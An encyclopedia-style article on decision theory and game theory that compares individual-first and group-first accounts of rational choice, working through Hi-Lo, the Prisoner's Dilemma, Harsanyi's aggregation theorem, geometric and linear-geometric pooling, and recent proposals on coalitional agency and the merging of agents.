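# Individual-first and group-first theories of rational choice, and games with joint utilities

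## Two ways to define rational choice for several agents

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its options. Game theory extends it to cases where the result of one agent's choice depends on what other agents choose. The standard versions of both start with individuals. Each person, firm or machine has its own preferences, represented by a numerical function, and anything a group wants or does must be derived from these individual functions. In a smaller literature in philosophy, economics and computer science, the theorist starts with what would be best for the group, works out which combination of actions would achieve it, and only then considers what each member should do or want. The two approaches can be called individual-first and group-first. Because they share most of their mathematics, the difference between them is easy to miss without first setting out what they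 share.

### Utility for one agent

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. When an agent is unsure which outcome an act will produce, it can multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add the results to get the act's expected utility. The basic rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats this rule as an account of how people ought to choose, though economists often use it to describe how people do choose.

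*Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) gives an example in which Alice chooses between a club, worth 100 to her, and a film or an evening at home, each worth 50. Bob, whom she cannot stand, spends 60% of his evenings at the club and the rest at the cinema. Meeting him lowers her utility by 90 at the club but only by 40 at the cinema, where she can try to ignore him. Her friend Carol is at the club 25% of the time and otherwise at the cinema, and Carol's company multiplies Alice's remaining utility by 1.5. Alice's expected utility is 51.75 for the club, 46.75 for the cinema and 50 for staying in, so she should go to the club, even though Bob is usually there and Carol usually isn't. Her utility depends on other people, and it could also depend on their happiness, since a utility function need not be selfish. But she assigns probabilities to where Bob and Carol will be, just as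 she would to the weather.

A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 is the usual justification for giving each outcome one number, rather than a list with a number for each thing the agent cares about (a vector payoff). In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's version, it rests on six axioms about preferences over outcomes and over lotteries, which are random draws among outcomes with known probabilities. The agent can compare any two outcomes or lotteries (completeness). If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C (transitivity). Swapping a prize in a lottery for one that the agent likes equally well leaves the lottery equally good (substitutability). Only the final probabilities matter, not the number of draws that produce them (decomposability). Between two lotteries over the same two prizes, the agent prefers the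 one with the bigger chance of the better prize (monotonicity). If the agent strictly ranks three outcomes, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one (continuity). An agent that satisfies all six axioms chooses as if it maximised the expected value of some function u. The proof constructs u by assigning 1 to the best outcome, 0 to the worst, and to any other outcome the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having it for sure and taking a chance p of the best against 1 − p of the worst. The values 0 and 1 are arbitrary, because k·u + c represents the same preferences for any positive k and any c. The theorem therefore fixes neither a zero nor a unit, which causes problems when adding up the utilities of different people.

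### Joint actions and equilibria

Alice's problem changes if Bob dislikes her too and picks his evenings to avoid her. She can then no longer take the 60% as given, because it depends on where Bob expects her to be, which in turn depends on what she expects him to do.

In game theory, an action is one of the options open to an agent. A joint action, which many authors call a profile, is a list a = (a₁, …, aₙ) with one action for each of n agents. An individual payoff function uᵢ assigns every joint action a number for how good it is for agent i. Agents may also randomise by choosing mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each of their actions. The payoffs then become expected payoffs.

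Agent i's best response to a₋ᵢ, the actions of all the other agents, is the action or mixture of actions that gives i the highest expected payoff. If i does not know what the others will do, it responds to its beliefs about what they will do. A Nash equilibrium is a joint action in which every agent's action is a best response to the others' actions, so no agent would gain by changing its action alone. Mixed strategies can form an equilibrium in the same sense.

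On this approach, the presence of other agents doesn't require a new concept of rationality. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote in 1996 that the acts of other agents are, like natural disasters, "just facts about an uncertain world" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, 2015). An agent considers other agents' utilities only to predict what they will do.

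An outside observer has less information for comparing outcomes. Shoham and Leyton-Brown suggest imagining that each agent's payoff is a sum of money in a different currency, with the exchange rates unknown. Ten units of currency A and three of B are better than nine of A and three of B, but nobody can tell whether they are better than nine of A and four of B. A joint action is Pareto optimal when no alternative beats it as in the first comparison, by being better for someone and worse for no one.

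### Hi-Lo and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Much of the argument between the two approaches concerns two small games. The payoffs below for both games come from *Team Reasoning* (Karpus and Gold 2016). Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| Hi-Lo | Hi | Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Hi | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Lo | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Prisoner's Dilemma | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C (cooperate) | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| D (defect) | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

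Hi-Lo is a common-payoff game because the two players' payoffs are equal in every cell, so their interests don't conflict. If the other player picks Hi, a player gets 2 by picking Hi and 0 by picking Lo. If the other player picks Lo, a player gets 1 by picking Lo and 0 by picking Hi. So Hi-Hi and Lo-Lo are both Nash equilibria.

There is also a third, mixed equilibrium. Suppose the column player picks Hi with probability p. The row player then expects 2p from Hi and 1 − p from Lo, which are equal when p = 1/3. The row player is willing to randomise only at that value, and the same holds with the roles reversed. So in this equilibrium each player picks Hi with probability 1/3 and Lo with probability 2/3. Each expects only 2/3, less than the 1 each gets from Lo-Lo. By the same calculation, a player who is unsure what the other will do should pick Hi if the probability of the other picking Hi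 seems greater than 1/3, and Lo if it seems smaller.

Only Hi-Hi is Pareto optimal, but this doesn't rule out the other equilibria. An equilibrium requires only that each action be best given the others, which is true of both Hi-Hi and Lo-Lo.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, D earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. D is therefore the only best response to any strategy, so D-D is the only equilibrium, pure or mixed. Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. When both defect, each gains 1 by not cooperating but misses the 2 that the other's cooperation would have added, so each ends up with 1 instead of 2.

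D-D is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto optimal, since C-C is better for both agents. C-D and D-C are Pareto optimal because any move away from either one hurts the lone defector, who gets 3.

Other numbers give the same game as long as a lone defector does best, followed by mutual cooperators, mutual defectors and the lone cooperator. *Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) adds the common condition that mutual cooperation must be better than an even chance of being the lone defector or the lone cooperator. This game meets that condition, since mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and the even chance gives an average of 1.5.

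### The two orders of definition

Individual-first work takes u₁, …, uₙ as given and can go on from there in two ways. One is to look for an equilibrium:

find e = (e₁, …, eₙ) such that uᵢ(eᵢ, e₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, e₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every action aᵢ.

This formula contains no function for the group. The group's behavior is the combination of its members' best responses, which is D-D in the Prisoner's Dilemma and can be any of three combinations in Hi-Lo.

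The other way is aggregation, which turns the individual functions into one for the group by means of a rule W:

G(a) = W(u₁(a), …, uₙ(a)).

The obvious W is a sum, and a theorem of John Harsanyi's gives conditions under which W has to be a weighted sum. The weights can change which outcome ranks highest. With the payoffs as printed, the sum in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 4 for C-C, 3 for the outcomes where only one player defects, and 2 for D-D, so C-C ranks highest. Multiplying the row player's payoffs by 3 doesn't change that player's preferences, but C-C then scores 6 + 2 = 8, while the outcome where only the row player defects scores 9 + 0 = 9. Choosing W therefore requires a way to compare one person's gains with another's, which the individual utilities don't provide.

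Group-first work starts at the other end, with a joint utility U that gives each joint action a single number for how good it is for the group:

find b = (b₁, …, bₙ) that maximises U(a₁, …, aₙ); member i then does bᵢ.

Gold and Sugden express this order as a pattern of inference, which is the core of what they and others call team reasoning. The premises are that we are the members of a certain group, each of us identifies with the group, each of us wants U to be as large as possible, and only one joint action achieves this. The conclusion is that each of us should do our part in that joint action.

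The group-first order depends on the premise that there is exactly one best joint action. Suppose two drivers approach each other in a country without traffic rules, and do equally well if both keep left or both keep right. U then has two maxima, so "do your part of the best joint action" does not determine which side either driver should keep to. The group-first order solves Hi-Lo, where one match is better than the other, but it does not solve the drivers' problem.

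A theorist can also use U to derive the members' utilities instead of their actions. The crudest way is to give every member U itself, which produces a common-payoff game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes another way, Wynn Stirling's theory of conditional games. In its last step, a member's utility for an action is the sum of the group's utility over everything the others might do, so it depends only on the member's own action. With the numbers from Hi-Lo, such a sum is 2 + 0 for Hi and 0 + 1 for Lo.

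### What a joint utility adds to an ordinary game

In an ordinary game, every player's payoff function is already defined over joint actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the row player's payoff for C has no definite value until the column player has also chosen an action. A utility over joint actions is therefore not new in itself. Since uᵢ and U take the same inputs, they must differ in some other way.

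In the Prisoner's Dilemma, part of the difference is that a joint utility contains information the payoff table lacks. The Pareto test uses the table's pairs of payoffs to rank C-C above D-D, but it doesn't rank the lopsided outcomes against either. A joint utility U has to rank them all, and the table doesn't determine which U to use. If U is the average of the two payoffs, C-C gets 2, the lopsided outcomes get 1.5 and D-D gets 1. If U counts only the row player's payoff, the best joint action is for the row player to defect and the column player to cooperate.

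In Hi-Lo, a joint utility U adds no information. As Karpus and Gold point out, replacing the players' payoffs with numbers that follow the group's ranking gives back the original game. Individual and group maximisers differ in which actions they vary. A best responder holds its belief about the other player fixed and varies only its own action, so it may choose Lo. An agent that maximises U over joint actions varies both actions at once, so it rejects Lo-Lo as inferior to Hi-Hi.

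The two differences are separable, as two Prisoner's Dilemmas show. In Gold and Sugden's example, a lone defector gets 10, mutual cooperators 8, mutual defectors 6 and a lone cooperator 0. The averages are 8 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 5 for the lopsided outcomes. If both players receive this average as their payoff but still choose separately, the game has the structure of Hi-Lo. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so changing the payoffs is not enough to rule it out. In the table above, the corresponding averages are 2, 1 and 1.5, which make C the better choice whether the other player cooperates or defects. The players then have reason to cooperate without thinking as a group. When the joint utility is the average, the difference depends on whether one person cooperating alone leaves the pair better or worse off than if neither had. If it leaves them worse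 off, individuals who care only about the group can still end up in mutual defection.

An individual-first theorist can reply, as Ken Binmore does, that people who care about their group simply have different individual payoffs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's example, concern for the team raises each player's payoff for C-C from 2 to 4. The game is then no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, because C-C becomes an equilibrium alongside D-D. The reply is sound, but it stays within individual-first theory. Although the payoffs now reflect concern for the group, each player still has a separate payoff function and plays a best response to the other's choice.

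The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is compatible with both definitions. Its axioms constrain the preferences of an agent, and the same entry lists a person, a bear, a bee, a firm and a country as possible agents. A given group's preferences over lotteries of joint actions may or may not satisfy all six axioms, but if they do, the group has a utility function in as full a sense as Alice does.

### Three claims that go under the name "group-first"

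"Group-first" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one may not support the others. The claim about source is that the group's utility comes from somewhere other than its members' utilities. The claim about agency is that the group is the unit that optimises. The claim about design is that somebody writes down the group's objective before settling the members' objectives.

The source claim has a simple formal test. If U comes from individual payoffs by way of some rule W, then two joint actions that give every member the same payoff must get the same value of U. In Hi-Lo both ways of failing to match pay 0, 0, so a joint utility that preferred one mismatch to the other would have to draw on something besides the players' payoffs. (The test has no grip on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where all four pairs of payoffs differ and some W, however bizarre, will reproduce any U you like.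 There one needs a further condition, for instance that U must rise when everyone's payoff rises.)

Someone can accept only the source claim. For example, two neighbours might belong to a club whose only purpose is to keep an old footpath open. Neither of them walks on it or benefits from it, so the club's ranking of outcomes does not follow from what is good for them. Yet each may decide alone where to spend Saturday clearing brambles, based on a guess about where the other will be. This is best-response reasoning with an unusual payoff, and it involves no designer.

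Gold and Sugden's treatment of the Prisoner's Dilemma is the opposite case. The group chooses, but in their worked example its utility is the average of the two individual payoffs, and nobody designed it. The philosopher Susan Hurley defended a more radical separation between the agent and the standard of success. *The limits of individualism are not the limits of rationality* (2003) is her short argument that judging actions by their consequences does not require the individual as a fixed unit of choice. Karpus and Gold report that, in her later work, I can see that a group I am only part of could bring about results I prefer to anything I could achieve as a separate agent. I can then have reason to act as part of that group, even though I still judge success by my own preferences.

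Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden, two of the founders of the theory of team reasoning, both held that every goal is some agent's goal, so one has to specify the agent before evaluating anything. They would probably say of the footpath club that each neighbour, choosing alone, has made the path a goal of her own. Their view casts doubt on the idea of a group objective without a group agent, but it is compatible with a group agent whose objective is an average of its members' payoffs.

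Another of Shoham and Leyton-Brown's examples isolates the design claim. Two people share a network, and each can run a correct version of its traffic protocol, which slows down when the line is congested, or a defective version, which does not. If both run the correct version, each has a delay of 1 millisecond, and if both run the defective one, each has a delay of 3. If only one runs the defective version, that user has no delay and the other has a delay of 4. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the network's operator wants to minimise total delay, which is 2 milliseconds if both run the correct version, 4 if one does and 6 if neither does. The operator has written an objective for the pair before thinking about what either user should want. But the objective is a plain sum of individual delays, which is legitimate because milliseconds are a common unit in a way that utilities are not,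 and the users still choose for themselves. The defective version saves its user exactly 1 millisecond whatever the other user does, so the operator can make the correct version each user's best response by imposing a charge for the defective one that a user minds more than 1 millisecond of delay.

Stirling's original problem was of this kind, but it concerned an artificial system that hands parts of a task to specialised sub-systems. The system gains efficiency by letting each sub-system pursue its own utility function; otherwise it would be an ordinary program calling its subroutines. But sub-systems with their own utility functions may work against each other or reach deadlock. The designer therefore wants them to play their games as individuals and yet reach only solutions that a team would have chosen.

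## Building a group's utility from individual utilities

Many aggregation rules look reasonable. A group could add up its members' utilities, multiply them, go by whoever is worst off, or take the total and subtract something for inequality. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that rules out all of these except adding, with a weight on each member's utility. The theorem's premises look uncontroversial, which makes it the strongest argument for the individual-first order.

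### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries over outcomes, and the outcomes can be joint actions. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives it three premises. Every member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The group's own preferences satisfy them too. And whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, which is a mild form of the Pareto condition. It follows that there are constants c₀, c₁, …, cₙ such that

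G(a) = c₀ + c₁u₁(a) + … + cₙuₙ(a).

These premises still allow negative weights, because a group that tried to minimize the total would also be indifferent whenever all its members were. Hänni rules out negative weights with the stronger condition that the group finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does. If the group must also prefer a lottery that is better for someone and worse for no one, every member gets a positive weight.

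Hänni uses a four-axiom version of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, in which the Independence axiom largely replaces substitutability. Under this axiom, if one lottery is at least as good as another, mixing both with the same chance of a third lottery doesn't change that.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the sum comes from in a case with two people, Ann and Bob. Set each person's utility to 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best, and write (a, b) for an outcome that is worth a to Ann and b to Bob. Set the group's utility to 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). Now compare two bets on a fair coin:

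- heads gives (a, b) and tails gives (0, 0);
- heads gives (a, 0) and tails gives (0, b).

In both bets, Ann has an even chance of a or 0, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0. Each is indifferent between the bets, so by the Pareto condition the group is too.

Let w be the group's utility for (1, 0), where Ann gets her best outcome and Bob his worst, and let v be its utility for (0, 1). Ann is indifferent between a utility of a for sure and a probability a of her best outcome, and Bob gets 0 either way, so (a, 0) is worth a·w to the group. Likewise, (0, b) is worth b·v. The group maximises expected utility, so its indifference between the two bets means ½G(a, b) = ½aw + ½bv. Doubling both sides gives G(a, b) = wa + vb, a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

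This derivation assumes that outcomes can be recombined freely, so that there is always an outcome with Ann at a and Bob at 0. Harsanyi relied on the same assumption but did not state it until 1992. Hänni's proof avoids this assumption by treating each utility function as a vector with one entry per outcome. If the group's vector were not a combination of the members' vectors and a constant, part of it would be at right angles to all of them. Shifting a little probability in that direction would then change the group's expected utility but no member's, which contradicts the Pareto condition.

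The two bets also show how much the Pareto condition excludes. If a = b, the first bet always leaves Ann and Bob equal, and the second always leaves one of them with nothing. A group that disliked unequal results would prefer the first, but the condition forbids this because Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the bets. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several philosophers and economists who respond by keeping the condition for certain outcomes and dropping it for uncertain ones. The condition also excludes what Harsanyi called "the separate interests of a superindividual state", and so excludes the footpath club, whose aim does not come from what is good for its members. A later section covers teams of this kind.

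### The weights

The derivation does not determine w and v, and philosophers disagree about whether they must come from comparing Ann's happiness with Bob's. John Broome argued in 1987 that the theorem assumes such comparisons, while Richard Jeffrey had claimed in 1971 that they follow from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Harsanyi, who thought neither. In their derivation, w represents the group's preferences, specifically how it ranks the outcome that is best for Ann and worst for Bob. Harsanyi thought that a rational group must act as if it could compare its members' happiness, just as a rational person deciding under uncertainty must act as if some probabilities were right, even without evidence for them.

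That is little help to a group that is still deciding what its preferences should be. If levels of well-being are comparable, it can adopt a principle of impartiality, by which two outcomes are equally good when they differ only in who has which level. Everyone's utility then has to be the same function of well-being. But the economist Amartya Sen objected that this function may not be a straight line. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units each then have a total utility of about 4.5, against 3.2 if one has 10 and the other 0, although total well-being is 10 both times. A group that maximises total utility would therefore give priority to the worse off instead of maximising total well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the objection, but they point out that under the theorem, the members' caution about risks to themselves still fixes how much the group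 cares about inequality between them. Someone with square-root utility, for example, would rather have 5 units for sure than an even chance of 10 or 0.

A more mechanical answer is to rescale every member's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then add the results, a method called relative utilitarianism. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, credits Dhillon and Mertens with the axioms that single out this method when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Rescaling solves the problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where tripling the row player's payoffs changed which outcome had the highest sum. Tripling them now makes no difference, and C-C has the highest sum at 2/3 + 2/3, compared with 1 when only one player defects.

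The drawback is that the weights depend on which outcomes are on the list. If we add a fifth outcome that the row player values at −6 and the column player at 0, the row player's scale covers 9 points instead of 3, so each point counts for a third as much. C-C then scores 8/9 + 6/9 = 14/9, but the outcome where only the column player defects scores 6/9 + 1 = 15/9, the highest total. Adding the fifth outcome has moved C-C out of first place, even though both players prefer C-C to the fifth outcome.

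### One hat for two people

Suppose there is one hat, and Alice and Bob each have utility 1 with it and 0 without it. The equally weighted sum of their utilities is 1 whether Alice or Bob gets the hat. If they toss a fair coin for it, the expected sum is also ½ + ½ = 1. A group that maximises this sum is therefore indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the hat to Alice.

With unequal weights, the coin toss is worse than giving the hat to the person with the greater weight. If Alice has weight w and gets the hat with probability p, the weighted sum is wp + (1 − w)(1 − p). This is a straight line in p, so its maximum is at one end unless w is ½. No weights make the coin better than both alternatives. With equal weights it only ties for first place, and the group would have to refuse it if the toss used up 1% of the hat's value.

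Many people think that the coin is better because it is fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite Peter Diamond, whose 1967 criticism of Harsanyi uses this kind of case, as an opponent of the Independence axiom. A defender of the sum could count "Alice wins the hat in a fair draw" as a better outcome than "Alice is handed the hat", but only if Alice and Bob care about the difference, and then their utilities already include it. If they don't care, the Pareto condition requires the group to be indifferent too.

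Multiplying the expected utilities gives a different result. Alice's expected utility is p and Bob's is 1 − p, so the product is p(1 − p). It is 0 if either of them gets the hat for sure, and it reaches its maximum of ¼ with a fair coin. The group must calculate each person's expected utility before multiplying. If it multiplied their utilities after the coin had landed, one factor would always be 0 and the coin would have no advantage.

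The general form is geometric aggregation:

G = u₁^ψ₁ · u₂^ψ₂ · … · uₙ^ψₙ,

where each uᵢ is an expected utility that is never negative and the weights ψᵢ add up to 1. If Alice and Bob divide $100 and both value money in proportion to the amount, a weighted sum gives everything to one of them or is indifferent between all splits. Geometric aggregation divides the money in proportion to the weights, so that a weight of 0.6 brings Alice $60.

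With equal weights, maximising G is the same as maximising the plain product, which is the rule John Nash proposed for bargaining, with each person's utility measured from what they would get if the talks broke down. Tripling one person's utilities triples the product for every option, so the choice of unit doesn't affect which option is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the players would both defect without an agreement, C-C gains each of them 1, for a product of 1. The lopsided outcomes leave the lone cooperator worse off than no agreement, so that player would reject them. C-C remains the best agreement even if one player's payoffs are tripled. Geometric aggregation avoids comparing units between people, but it needs a zero point for each of them. Where the breakdown point lies can be just as contentious, because a player who can make the breakdown worse for the other side will get a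 better deal.

Harsanyi's theorem implies that geometric aggregation must violate one of its premises, and that premise is Independence. Giving Alice the hat and giving Bob the hat both score 0, so the group is indifferent between them. Independence requires the group to stay indifferent when each option is mixed with an even chance of giving Bob the hat. But the first mixture is a fair coin flip between Alice and Bob, which scores ¼, while the second still gives Bob the hat for sure and scores 0.

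### What Independence protects

The usual defence of Independence is about what happens after the coin lands. If it comes up for Alice, handing over the hat now scores 0 and tossing again scores ¼, so a group that follows its ranking at every moment keeps tossing and never hands it over.

The same instability can leave both members worse off. Suppose a hat will arrive in the post, equally likely to be red or blue. The red hat is worth 10 to Alice and 2 to Bob, and the blue one is worth 2 to Alice and 10 to Bob. If the group waits until the hat arrives and then maximises the product, it tosses a coin for either colour. Each person's expected utility is then 5 for one colour and 1 for the other, which averages 3. An equally weighted sum gives the red hat to Alice and the blue one to Bob, so each expects 5 and both prefer the sum.

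Scott Garrabrant, who developed the case for geometric aggregation in decision theory, rejects Independence because he thinks a rational agent should be able to keep commitments about how to decide. Such commitments do deal with both examples. If the group chooses its plan before the post arrives, the plan with the highest product is also red for Alice and blue for Bob, at 5 × 5 = 25. But once the red hat has arrived, flipping a coin has the highest product, and the group keeps to its plan only because it committed to it. A group that adds utilities needs no commitment, because its ranking stays the same.

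The defence is weaker when some members are consistently luckier than others. If every hat that arrives is worth 2 to Alice and 10 to Bob, maximizing the equally weighted sum gives Bob all of them, and Alice has no reason to join. Raising her weight doesn't help much, since she gets no hats while her weight is less than five times Bob's and all of them once it is more. Independence therefore keeps a group consistent over time without ensuring that each member has a reason to belong.

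### When members believe different things

So far everyone has agreed about the probabilities. Suppose a project pays Ann +2 and Bob −3 if some state s holds, and Ann −3 and Bob +2 if it does not. Ann gives s a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1. Ann expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, and Bob, with the states swapped, also expects 1.5. Both want to go ahead, although together they lose 1 in either state.

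A group that adds its members' payoffs with equal weights will reject the project whatever it believes about s, while the Pareto condition requires it to accept. Unequal weights can lead it to accept, but only by favouring one member. Brandl reports a 1995 theorem by the economist Philippe Mongin that generalises this conflict. Unless all members share the same beliefs, a group that maximises expected utility and satisfies the full Pareto condition must adopt one member's preferences.

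Mongin later argued that the Pareto condition is at fault, because a unanimous preference can be spurious, meaning that it rests on beliefs that contradict each other. For example, Ann gains on average from the project only if the probability of s is above 0.6, and Bob gains only if it is below 0.4. No single probability would justify the project for both, so if they agreed on the probability of s, at least one of them would withdraw.

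One fix is to restrict the condition to choices where the disagreement is irrelevant. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler applied it only to options whose results depend on events to which all members assign the same probability. They proved that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and that its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that such a group doesn't learn properly. His example is a duel between two gentlemen. The first values winning at 1 and losing at −5, and the second values them at 1 and 0. There are three states: the first man is stronger and would win, the second is stronger and would win, or the second has a better weapon and would win. The first man gives these states probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.7. As with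 Ann and Bob, each expects to gain from the duel. An evenly weighted group gives a utility of 0.5 to a win by the first man and −2 to a win by the second. Averaging the men's beliefs gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so the group expects −0.75 and opposes the duel.

Then everyone learns that the second man has no better weapon. By Bayes' rule, the group should drop the third state and scale up the probabilities of the other two from 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.83 and 0.17, which makes the duel worth about +0.08 to the group. But if the two men update their own beliefs and the group averages the results, it gets 0.72 and 0.28, and the duel is worth −0.19, so the group doesn't do what it had planned to do on hearing this news.

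The results differ because the first man had given the news a probability of 0.9 and the second only 0.3. Applying Bayes' rule to their averaged beliefs gives the first man's opinion three times the weight of the second's, while averaging their beliefs again after each has updated gives the two opinions equal weight.

Dietrich's linear-geometric rule keeps the weighted sum for utilities and multiplies the probabilities:

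P(s) = k · p₁(s)^β₁ · p₂(s)^β₂ · … · pₙ(s)^βₙ,

where the βᵢ are not negative and add up to 1, and k makes the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. Under this rule the ratio between the group's probabilities for two states depends only on the members' ratios for the same two states. Learning that some third state is false leaves all of these ratios alone, so it makes no difference whether the group updates before or after combining. In the duel the group ends up with 0.80 and 0.20 either way, and now narrowly favours fighting.

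Dietrich proves that, when the members' values are fixed, a rule meets four conditions if and only if it is linear-geometric. The conditions are that the group maximises expected utility, that its preferences change by Bayes' rule when everyone learns something, that they vary continuously with the members' preferences, and that the group is indifferent between two options when all the members are and they agree about every probability. If values can vary too, the weights may depend on the members' values but not on their beliefs. Harsanyi's theorem is the special case with a single state, where the members cannot disagree about probabilities.

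The theorem excludes the case of exactly two states, where averaging beliefs also meets all the conditions. Ann and Bob's project has only two states. With equal weights, both methods give s a probability of ½, and the group turns the project down. The methods differ in the duel only because it has a third state, since with two states any news that rules one out leaves no uncertainty.

The Pareto condition that Dietrich keeps is very weak. It allows a group to accept a bet that every member expects to lose on, even when the members agree on the probability of the event that decides it. Suppose two people both give state 1 a probability of 0.5, but one gives states 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.4. Multiplying these probabilities with equal weights and rescaling raises the group's probability for state 1 to about 0.56. Now suppose a bet gains each person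 1 in state 1 and costs each 1.1 otherwise. Both members expect to lose 0.05, but the group expects to gain and accepts.

Dietrich's justification is that such agreement can be spurious, because people may reach the same conclusion for contradictory reasons. For example, some people may think that leaving the European Union harms the British economy because government advisers said so and are truthful, and others because the advisers denied it and are mistaken. The argument has some force in this example but less in the bet, where the two people disagree only about states with the same payoff.

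Brandl keeps the members' agreement in such cases and gives up Bayesian learning for the group. His main condition concerns a group that is indifferent between two options and then gains a new member whose beliefs differ from the group's in no way that matters to them. The group should then break the tie in the new member's favour. With several further conditions, such as treating all members alike, it follows that the group must average beliefs and add utilities scaled from 0 to 1. Dietrich conjectures that no rule can have both advantages unless one member dictates the group's beliefs. The choice between averaging and multiplying is therefore a choice between respecting more of what the members agree on and having a group that can stick to its plans. (Andrew Critch has studied what happens if the group keeps the full Pareto condition and lets its members' weights shift as their predictions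 succeed or fail, a result that comes up again under games with several objectives.)

### Ngo's objection and the replies to it

In 2025 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised an objection that applies even when beliefs agree. Suppose Alice and Bob both value cakes in proportion to their number, and want to merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. That agent will give all the cakes to Alice, give them all to Bob, or be indifferent, in which case the slightest incentive could make it favour either of them. They could toss a coin to decide whose agent to build, but the loser would have a strong incentive to back out. Ngo argues that once two agents have merged, no mechanism is left for respecting the interests of each separately. Alice and Bob also have to learn each other's utilities before they merge, and the easiest way is to ask, which gives each a reason to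 lie.

He proposed that a group should settle on a procedure instead of a utility function. The procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly. A familiar example is dividing a cake by letting one person cut and the other choose. He calls the broader idea coalitional agency. Its agents consist of subagents that compete and cooperate, perhaps by trading in a prediction market about what will happen, bidding for control of actions and voting on values. The idea is still a sketch, and no theorem supports it yet.

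One reply was that if Alice's utility really is proportional to the number of cakes she gets, she has nothing to complain about. She should prefer getting all the cakes, plus a crumb, in half of the situations to getting half of the cakes in every situation. This is the bargain that made the red and blue hats worth 5 to each person. If each extra cake matters less to her than the last, maximizing a weighted sum already produces a compromise. With square-root utilities and 100 cakes, an even split gives a total of about 14, compared with 10 if one person takes everything. Ngo agreed, but thought that such bargains would fail as soon as conditions were less than ideal.

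Another reply appealed to Pareto optimality. Two agents that merge would not knowingly pass up a gain for both, and if lotteries are available, every Pareto optimal result maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo answered with the example of a marriage in which each spouse is responsible for some of the decisions. Without perfect communication, their choices will sometimes clash, which is not Pareto optimal. Letting one spouse make all the decisions, while taking the other's wishes into account, might in theory be better for both. But few people would agree to this, because nothing would make the spouse in charge keep considering the other's wishes.

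Artificial agents may be able to get around the problem of trust. In a proposal that goes back to Tim Freeman, two AI systems jointly supervise the construction of a successor whose program both have inspected, then hand over their resources to it. Ngo accepts that this could work if the program contains an explicit utility function, but not if it is a neural network that neither can interpret. He adds that an agent might benefit from rewriting its own preferences before the merger. For example, an agent that claimed to get very angry without cake could make the claim true to strengthen its bargaining position.

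The replies answer the complaint about cakes but largely fail to answer the one about power. Harsanyi's premises concern what a group prefers and place no condition on who acts on those preferences. A planner who knows everyone's utilities can use a weighted sum, but members who still make their own decisions also need a reason to act on it.

### When every member gains from being combined

Later in 2025, Lee, Kondor and Ngo gave a formal version of the question of who benefits in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent by a single probability distribution over outcomes, which stands for both what the agent expects and what it favours. The agent acts by drawing an outcome at random from this distribution, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose the logarithm because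 training a language model to predict the text in its data maximises the logarithm of the probability it gives that text.

Agents combine by logarithmic pooling, which multiplies weighted probabilities just as Dietrich's rule does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the members' utilities, so the group's utility has Harsanyi's form. However, the group draws outcomes at random, while Harsanyi's group would pick the best. A member gains if its expected utility is higher when the group draws the outcome than when the member draws it alone.

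For example, two friends are choosing a restaurant. The first chooses Thai food 80% of the time, Mexican 19% and Indian 1%, while the second chooses Thai 80% of the time, Mexican 1% and Indian 19%. If they pool their utilities with equal weights, they choose Thai about 90% of the time and each of the others about 5%. Each friend's expected utility rises from −0.540 to −0.509. If they averaged their probabilities instead, they would choose Thai 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, and each friend's expected utility would fall to about −0.81.

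Lee and colleagues give a formula for the gain:

gain = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

H is the entropy of a distribution, which measures how spread out it is, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the group's distribution P is from the member's own. For the first friend, the formula gives 0.540 − 0.389 − 0.120 = 0.031. A member gains only if the group is more decisive than the member, with an entropy lower by more than the divergence. Averaging the members' distributions can never make everyone gain, and it makes at least one member lose unless the distributions are identical, because the entropy of an average is at least as high as the members' average entropy.

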